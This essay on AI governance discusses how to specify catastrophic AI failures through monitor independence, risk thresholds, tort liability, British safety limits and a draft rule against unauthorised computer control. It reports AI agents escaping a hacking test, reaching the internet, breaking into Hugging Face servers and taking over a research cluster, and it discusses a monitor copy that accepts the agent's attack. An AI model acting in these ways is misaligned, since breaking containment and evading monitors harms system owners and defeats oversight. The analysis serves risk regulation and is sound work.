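Independence is probably the hardest condition to meet. Suppose an agent attempts a break-in during one task in 10,000, and a monitor misses one attempt in 100. If the two failures are independent, an attempt goes unnoticed once in a million tasks. But if the monitor is a copy of the same model, the reasoning that led the agent to attempt the break-in may also lead the monitor to accept it. If the monitor then misses half of the attempts, one goes unnoticed in every 20,000 tasks, 50 times as often. Most of the agents that METR examined joined the attack on Hugging Face, which shows how closely the behaviour of similar agents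 can be linked.

### The case for trying anyway

Engineers can apply the ban on single failures without any of these numbers. An engineer applying it to OpenAI's hacking test would have assumed that the shared service for installing software would fail to contain the agents, then checked whether anything else separated them from the internet. The engineer could have found that nothing else did without estimating how likely an escape was.

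Numerical limits may also be realistic for the systems around a model. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend guards, simpler programs that do much the same job as a robot's safety filter. A guard that blocks every network connection outside a short approved list does not have to analyse the agent's plans, so engineers can specify and test it much more thoroughly than the model. But it protects only the connections it controls, so Bloomfield and Rushby advise several layers of defence.

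Recording the assumptions behind a grade lets other people check them. Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond within four seconds was wrong, but it was specific enough for the reviewers to look for supporting evidence and find none. If a developer grades an agent's escape as minor because it expects its staff to step in, it can state how quickly they will do so and test that with unannounced drills, including some with several alerts at once.

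A reasonable objection is that a precise figure would make guesswork look like measurement. The Concorde calculation also used rough estimates, but it started from an accident rate, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI catastrophes. Bloomfield and Rushby reduce this problem by asking assessors to judge both how safe the system is and how confident they are in that answer. They want developers to set out both judgments in an assurance case and record the doubts raised against it. An assurance case is a more general form of the safety case, which OpenAI has described as an aspiration.

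Neither judgment determines how much risk is acceptable. Bloomfield and Rushby treat that as a social and political question that depends on who bears the risk and who benefits. They point to Britain, where a public inquiry into nuclear safety led the safety regulator to publish how it decides which risks people should have to tolerate.

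## Specifying catastrophic failures before they happen

Someone who wants to stop an AI system from killing a million people has no accident rate to start from, as aircraft regulators could have, and no injury, as a court does. No court could repair such a harm afterwards, and courts might no longer be functioning. So that person has to decide beforehand which outcomes belong in the failure set and how much effort each one deserves.

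### Listing kinds of harm

A specifier who uses foreseeability has to describe a harm before it happens, and can list either mechanisms or categories. A mechanism might be "an agent orders DNA from a supplier that does not screen its customers," and a category might be "an engineered disease kills many people." In the Mississippi case of the burning rat, no list of mechanisms would have included the rat, but the category "gasoline catches fire near an open flame" would have covered the accident.

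Categories also keep the list short. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) uses a scheme that sorts most of 1,725 documented AI risks into 24 groups. A specifier would have to rewrite some of these groups as states of the world before adding them to a failure set. "Competitive dynamics", which experts rated among the five most severe, is a cause of harm rather than an outcome. "Dangerous capabilities" overlaps with "weapons and cyberattacks", since a model that helps someone make a bioweapon fits both.

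Some harms can be foreseen even if they have never happened. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025), requested by Governor Newsom, advises legislators to use modelling, simulation and adversarial testing as well as observed harms. But some harms may fit no category that anyone has thought of. For these, *The AI Liability Puzzle and A Fund-Based Work-Around* (Erdélyi and Erdélyi, 2020) proposes guarantee schemes, at least partly funded by the AI industry, to pay victims whose lawsuits would fail. Such schemes could work for an unexpected injury, but no fund could make up for a catastrophe.

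Foreseeability is also a poor way to rank dangers, because almost everything is foreseeable in broad categories, including outcomes that most experts consider far-fetched.

### Choosing the careful person

No developer has a record of preventing AI catastrophes, so the reasonable-person test has no obvious comparator. The natural candidate is a careful AI developer. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) cites an estimate by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that the odds of a civilisation-wide catastrophe are between 10% and 25%. Anthropic still builds frontier models, and it may have good reasons, such as a belief that less careful companies would otherwise lead. But a comparator modelled on the industry's leaders would go ahead at those odds. Under *The T.J. Hooper*, a court can reject a whole industry's practice,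 but it then needs another standard of care to replace it.

*The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) considers what probability of catastrophe a benevolent social planner would accept in return for faster economic growth. The planner counts everyone's gains and losses, which a company has little reason to do. But nobody appointed the planner, and the people who might die have no say in how much risk is acceptable.

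A specifier could instead imagine a careful person exposed to the risk. The experts Saeri and colleagues surveyed judged AI users and the general public the most vulnerable, and developers and governments the most responsible for acting. Someone who shares the danger but not the profits would probably want more precautions than a careful developer. The case for using this person as the standard is strongest when the harm is irreversible, because the victims can't be compensated later for a risk they would have refused.

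### A million lives in Hand's inequality

The risk-utility test at least accounts for how bad the outcome would be. If a catastrophe would kill one million people and each life is valued at $10 million, the loss, L, is $10 trillion. Under Judge Hand's inequality, a yearly probability of 1 in 100,000 justifies spending up to $100 million a year on precautions that would remove the risk, and a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 justifies up to $10 billion a year.

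Nobody can measure which of these figures is right, because even at the higher one an observer might wait a thousand years for one event, and the technology changes every few months. Expert opinion doesn't narrow the range much. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) lists individual estimates of the chance of an existential disaster from below 0.01% to 99.9%, and notes that people define the disaster differently.

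To get more comparable answers, Saeri and colleagues questioned 272 experts in three rounds in late 2025, letting them see one another's reasoning and revise their ratings. If organisations and governments carried on as they were, the experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for 18 of the 24 risks. With practical precautions, five risks remained above 10%, and all 24 were above 5%. The highest figure among the most severe risks was 21.5%, for dangerous capabilities, or about 4.7% a year.

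Putting that number into the inequality gives very different results depending on which of the study's thresholds for catastrophe is used. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. At $10 million a life, $100 billion is equivalent to only 10,000 deaths, so a 4.7% probability justifies $470 billion of care a year on the first threshold and $4.7 billion on the second. Saeri and colleagues also describe the percentages as summaries of expert belief, not as real-world frequencies.

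The $10 trillion estimate for L is also doubtful, and probably too low. Economists derive the value of a life from what people will pay to reduce small risks to themselves. Multiplying that value by a million leaves out what happens to the survivors when hospitals, food supplies or governments stop working.

The inequality is more useful for working backward from a developer's decision to the probability it implies. Turning down a $1 billion precaution that would remove the whole yearly risk makes sense only if the probability is below 1 in 10,000. If the precaution would remove only a tenth of the risk, the threshold is 1 in 1,000. A regulator can't check the true probability, but it can ask the developer to state and defend the one it is relying on.

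### When a firm cannot pay

In theory, liability should make developers take this much care on their own, but no company can pay out more than it has. Suppose a developer has $50 billion in assets and insurance, and would be liable for every death.

| Yearly probability of a million deaths | Expected harm per year | Developer's expected payment per year |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100,000 | $100 million | $500,000 |
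| 1 in 1,000 | $10 billion | $50 million |

In both rows the developer bears 0.5% of the expected harm. It has enough money to pay damages for 5,000 deaths, so the other 995,000 add nothing to what it pays. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil makes the same point in Noema, arguing that once the damages would bankrupt a company, it has no financial reason to care how much worse the harm gets. Its managers may have other reasons to care, including their own survival, but the law no longer adds to those reasons.

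Weil's *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* proposes making developers pay for catastrophic risk before a catastrophe happens. When an AI system causes a smaller harm that a court can compensate and that is related to a catastrophic risk, the developer would pay punitive damages for taking that risk, on top of compensation for the harm.

Suppose, as a simplified example, that a release has a 1 in 100,000 chance of killing a million people. The expected loss is $100 million, but no court could collect damages for a disaster of that size. The release also has a 1 in 10 chance of causing a smaller, related accident. If a court would add $1 billion in punitive damages after that accident, the developer faces an expected cost of $100 million when it decides whether to release.

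The jury would have to estimate the catastrophic risk. In *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, Weil asks what a reasonable person with the defendant's information would have estimated, and accepts that there may be no single correct answer. The estimate matters a great deal because a jury that put the probability at 1 in 1,000 would award $100 billion instead of $1 billion, which would bankrupt the developer in the table and bring back the original problem.

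The proposal also depends on near misses. If the smaller accident had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening, the award would again have to be $100 billion. Weil concedes, in the discussion below *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, that the scheme would work badly if near misses are rare or if developers expect them to be. A developer might also prevent the small accidents without making the large one less likely, for example by blocking clumsy break-ins but not skilful ones. Weil would therefore award the extra damages only to the extent that the best precautions against the small harm would also reduce the large risk. This is the right condition, but to apply it, a jury would need a good theory of how catastrophes happen.

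American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages currently require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never occurred. In State Farm v. Campbell (2003), the Supreme Court indicated that punitive damages of ten or more times the compensation will seldom be constitutional. An award of $1 billion on top of $20 million in compensation would be 50 times the compensation. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to change the law, but a statute would not remove the constitutional limit.

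The attack on Hugging Face is the sort of near miss Weil has in mind, but it might not have triggered the damages, because somebody first has to win compensation and negligence law rarely covers purely economic losses. Weil would also hold developers strictly liable under the doctrine on abnormally dangerous activities, but that doctrine concerns physical harm. Mark Geistfeld, who leads the American Law Institute's project on AI liability, argues in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms* (2026) that strict liability could hurt the people it is meant to protect by making insurance much more expensive.

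Weil proposes that legislatures require developers to carry more insurance as a model's dangerous capabilities grow, so that a developer must persuade an insurer to cover the model before training or releasing it. This may be the most practical part of the plan, because it involves a cautious outsider early. But an insurer answers to its own shareholders and can also go bankrupt, so it has little reason to distinguish between a catastrophe that would ruin it and one ten times worse.

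Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung regard tort law as a stopgap until proper regulation arrives. Weil (2024) replies in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* that liability directly addresses the core problem, which is that developers impose risks on other people. This argument is strong for harms that courts can compensate, but much weaker for a catastrophe without warning shots, where somebody has to set a limit in advance.

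### Limits on probability

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) examines the most direct way to specify catastrophic failures in advance, which is to set risk thresholds. A risk threshold is the maximum acceptable probability of a given harm. For example, a developer might be required to ensure that a model does not raise the chance of a certain amount of cybercrime damage by more than a stated number of percentage points. Risk thresholds are closer to what people care about than capability thresholds or limits on training computation.

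Their advice is to use the risk threshold mainly to set the capability threshold. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a regulator allows a model to add at most 1 in 10,000 to the yearly chance of a mass-casualty biological attack:

1. Analysts estimate a 10% chance that some group will attempt an attack in a given year.
2. The model may then raise an attempt's chance of success by no more than 0.1 percentage points, because 0.1 × 0.001 = 0.0001.
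3. Testers work out what score on biology tasks corresponds to that much help.
4. That score becomes the capability threshold, above which the developer needs stronger safeguards.

If the analysts think an attempt has only a 1% chance, the model may give ten times as much help. The arithmetic is easy, but the first and third steps are guesses. Companies know how people use their models, while governments have the intelligence about terrorists, so neither can do the whole calculation alone.

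The main advantage of a numerical risk limit, which OpenAI's Preparedness Framework lacks, is that the developer commits to it before seeing the result. It can't decide afterwards that whatever risk it found is acceptable. But the developer can still produce a low estimate, and the limit gives it more reason to. Koessler and colleagues therefore want risk thresholds to inform decisions without determining them, at least until estimates improve.

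Other industries offer little guidance on how high to set the limit. Among the limits that Koessler and colleagues cite, the acceptable yearly chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people ranges from 1 in a million to 1 in 100 billion. It also matters which risks a limit covers. American regulators once set separate limits of 30 in a million for each of three dangers from a rocket launch, then replaced them with a single limit of 100 in a million for all three. If a developer could define its own risk categories, it could increase the total risk it is allowed by splitting one category into several, each with its own limit.

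Later work suggests that practice has not caught up. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recommends thresholds specific enough for different evaluators with the same resources to agree on whether a model has crossed them. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) finds that developers still mostly use capabilities as a proxy for risk, and that they measure "marginal risk", the risk a model adds, against inconsistent baselines. The choice of baseline can determine the result. If ten companies each release five models a year, and each release is allowed to add 1 in 10,000 to the existing risk, together they could add 1 in 200 in a year without any company exceeding the limit.

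Koessler and colleagues call regulators the most legitimate actors to define these thresholds. Regulators answer to elected governments, while companies that set their own thresholds would be judging themselves. But a regulator that relied on the companies' estimates would control the threshold and not the estimates compared with it.

### Fifty deaths in one accident

*Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from Britain's Health and Safety Executive, the workplace safety regulator, treats an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if its estimated frequency is above 1 in 5,000 a year. California's SB 53 also uses a threshold of about 50 casualties, but it requires only a "foreseeable and material" risk, with no stated probability.

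The British figure comes from Canvey Island, on the Thames, where a cluster of hazardous installations stood near people's homes. Parliament discussed reports on the danger, and after improvements ministers judged it to be just tolerable. HSE based its limit on that judgment. This gives the limit a stronger democratic basis than anything in a developer's framework, although it reflects a level of danger that ministers accepted at an existing site, and nobody had asked the residents to choose that level.

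When HSE published its reasoning on nuclear risks, it argued that people should have an accurate account of the dangers around them. Many experts had thought the public would not understand or want the figures.

Even this limit has less legal force than it appears to. HSE treats it as a guideline and applies it directly only to major industrial installations. Its *Guidance on ALARP Decisions in COMAH*, which covers sites that could have major accidents, says HSE does not currently enforce reductions in purely societal risks, meaning those that matter because of the total number of people who might die.

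This limit would be hard to apply to AI. If the permitted frequency falls in proportion to the number of deaths, an accident that kills a million people may occur no more than once in 100 million years, which no developer could demonstrate. HSE's approach to uncertainty may be more helpful. When nobody knows how likely an event is, HSE assumes that it will happen and concentrates on the consequences. A specifier who did the same would put the outcome in the failure set without waiting for a probability. Taken literally, though, this approach would justify almost any precaution against any disaster that somebody can imagine, so the specifier still needs a reason to take one scenario more seriously than another.

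### Preparedness and red lines

Kolt (2024), in *Algorithmic Black Swans*, doubts that regulators can predict the worst AI harms and proposes "algorithmic preparedness" instead. A black swan is an extreme event that is hard to predict but easy to explain afterwards. Kolt offers five principles for regulators: anticipation (looking ahead), diversification (using several kinds of safeguard), scalability (choosing safeguards that can grow with the technology), experimentation (continuing to test them) and recalibrating risk (giving rare disasters more weight).

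These principles describe how to maintain a failure set but not what belongs in it. Regulators would decide that, within the authority the legislature gave them, and could add an outcome before it had ever happened. The drawback is that officials would be restricting companies based on a forecast. A legislature could require officials to publish the forecast and review it regularly. Bommasani and colleagues similarly recommend ways to update thresholds, including replacing the metric.

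International red lines would be more rigid. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, governments said they intended to identify thresholds for severe AI risk, and 16 companies promised to set out thresholds at which a risk would be "deemed intolerable". Each company could choose what to measure and where to set its thresholds, so the companies had no common limit.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* argues that avoiding extinction would require coordination among all the relevant companies and governments. A ratified treaty has a strong claim to legitimacy for harms that cross borders, but the few countries with leading developers would have the most influence over the text, while people everywhere would bear the risk. A treaty also needs inspectors. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without a body to verify compliance,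 and the Soviet Union ran a large secret weapons programme after joining it.

A ban would give inspectors something to look for if it named a state that comes before the catastrophe, such as a model copying itself to computers outside its developer's control. Banning AI systems that cause mass death would change little, because hardly any developer intends to cause it.

### What the public would accept

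In surveys, the people at risk can say how safe they expect AI to be. In the University of Queensland's *New research reveals a huge AI safety expectation gap* (2026), 94% of 933 Australians expected AI to be at least as safe as commercial aviation. The university says that aviation causes about 150 deaths a year, a risk of one in 30 million per flight, and that experts assess the risk from AI as at least 4,000 times higher. Noetel (2026) adds that nine in ten said safeguards such as mandatory testing and independent audits would increase their trust.

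The answer is clear, but turning it into a limit requires further choices because AI has no equivalent of a flight. If "as safe as aviation" means 150 expected deaths a year, a catastrophe that kills a million people could happen once in about 6,700 years, which is about 15,000 times as often as the extended British limit would allow. Most respondents would probably reject that rate, because people tend to fear one disaster more than the same number of deaths spread over many years. Similarly, according to *HSE's COMAH Safety Reports*, judgments about precautions should reflect "large numbers of people being killed in one go".

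Survey respondents can also ask for AI to be as safe as aviation without having to give up a medical discovery or a cheaper service. And 933 Australians can't consent on behalf of anyone else. A legislature could reasonably treat their answers as good evidence that present risks exceed what the public wants, but it would have to choose the numerical risk limit itself.

### An illustration: control of someone else's computer

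The following entry is only an illustration of how a specifier might combine these ideas. No legislature or company has adopted it.

| Element | Draft wording |
|---|---|
| Outcome | An AI agent runs commands on a computer, or changes how it works, without permission from the person entitled to control it. |
| Severity | Any such event is a failure, whatever the damage. Grade 1: one machine, with no lasting effect. Grade 2: private data, credentials or several organisations. Grade 3: machines on which lives depend. |
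| Earlier warning states | An agent in a closed test reaches the internet, holds credentials that nobody gave it, or falsifies its logs. The developer must stop the job. |
| Exceptions | The owner agreed beforehand, for named machines; a court order or other legal authority allows it; or the agent used a public service as its owner offers it. Testing and non-release are not exceptions. |
| Decider | The legislature sets the wording. A regulator with access to unreleased models rules on disputed cases, and courts review its rulings. |
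| Burden of proof | Before a test, the developer shows that no single fault would let an agent out. After an event, the regulator shows that the commands ran, and the developer shows permission. |

The outcome is defined as a category, so it applies however the agent got in. The ban on single faults comes from aviation and does not require a probability estimate. *Engineering a Safer World*, an essay reviewing Nancy Leveson's book of the same name, describes loss of control as usually a breach at some level of oversight followed by escalation, rather than one decisive moment. The warning states are based on this account.

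The draft would have required OpenAI to stop the job on 26 May 2026, when an agent reached the internet. The break-in on 9 July at an application run by Modal's customer would have counted as the first failure, and the break-in at Hugging Face's servers two days later would have counted as a Grade 2 failure. Nobody would have needed to count casualties, decide whether the servers were "hardened" or ask whether the model was on the market.

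The draft is too broad in some cases. It counts an agent as failing at Grade 1 if it uses an old shared password to restart a colleague's printer, or breaks into an infected computer to remove a virus. If agents carry out 10 million tasks a day and one in a million involves a trivial intrusion, the regulator receives 3,650 reports a year and may overlook the one that matters. Monthly summaries for Grade 1 failures would help. Fearnley and Habli (2025) describe the general problem in *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence*. Safety engineers traditionally dealt with harm to health, property and the environment, and AI researchers have since stretched "safety" to cover new and milder harms. The wider meaning draws attention to neglected harms, but it can also make serious ones seem ordinary.

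Criminal misuse is a harder case. If someone tells a released model to hack a bank and it succeeds, the entry should count this as a failure even if the developer took every sensible precaution, because the bank suffers the same harm either way. A court could separately decide whether the developer must pay, using the ordinary negligence test.

The draft also misses an agent that floods a hospital's website with traffic until it crashes, because the agent never controls the hospital's computers. It may miss an agent that copies private files from an unprotected public folder, because that agent may run only the commands on the server that every visitor uses. And it misses the agents' takeover of OpenAI's own research cluster if the company counts as having permitted whatever its agents did there. A specifier could fix this last gap by requiring permission for the particular action, but that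 would lead to more arguments about what a developer had allowed.

"Permission" is the weakest word in the draft because the person who gives it may not control everything the test affects. A customer who rents computers from a cloud company can permit a test of its own application but not of the machines it runs on, and an agent may be unable to identify the boundary between them. The victim may also be in another country, whose government had no part in choosing the regulator. The legislature could protect foreign owners on the same terms as its own citizens, but it could not make a foreign developer submit to inspection.

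The draft was also easier to write because the July attack had already happened. A model could help someone design a pathogen without ever accessing another person's computer, so that failure would need its own entry, and the specifier would have no comparable event to test the wording against.
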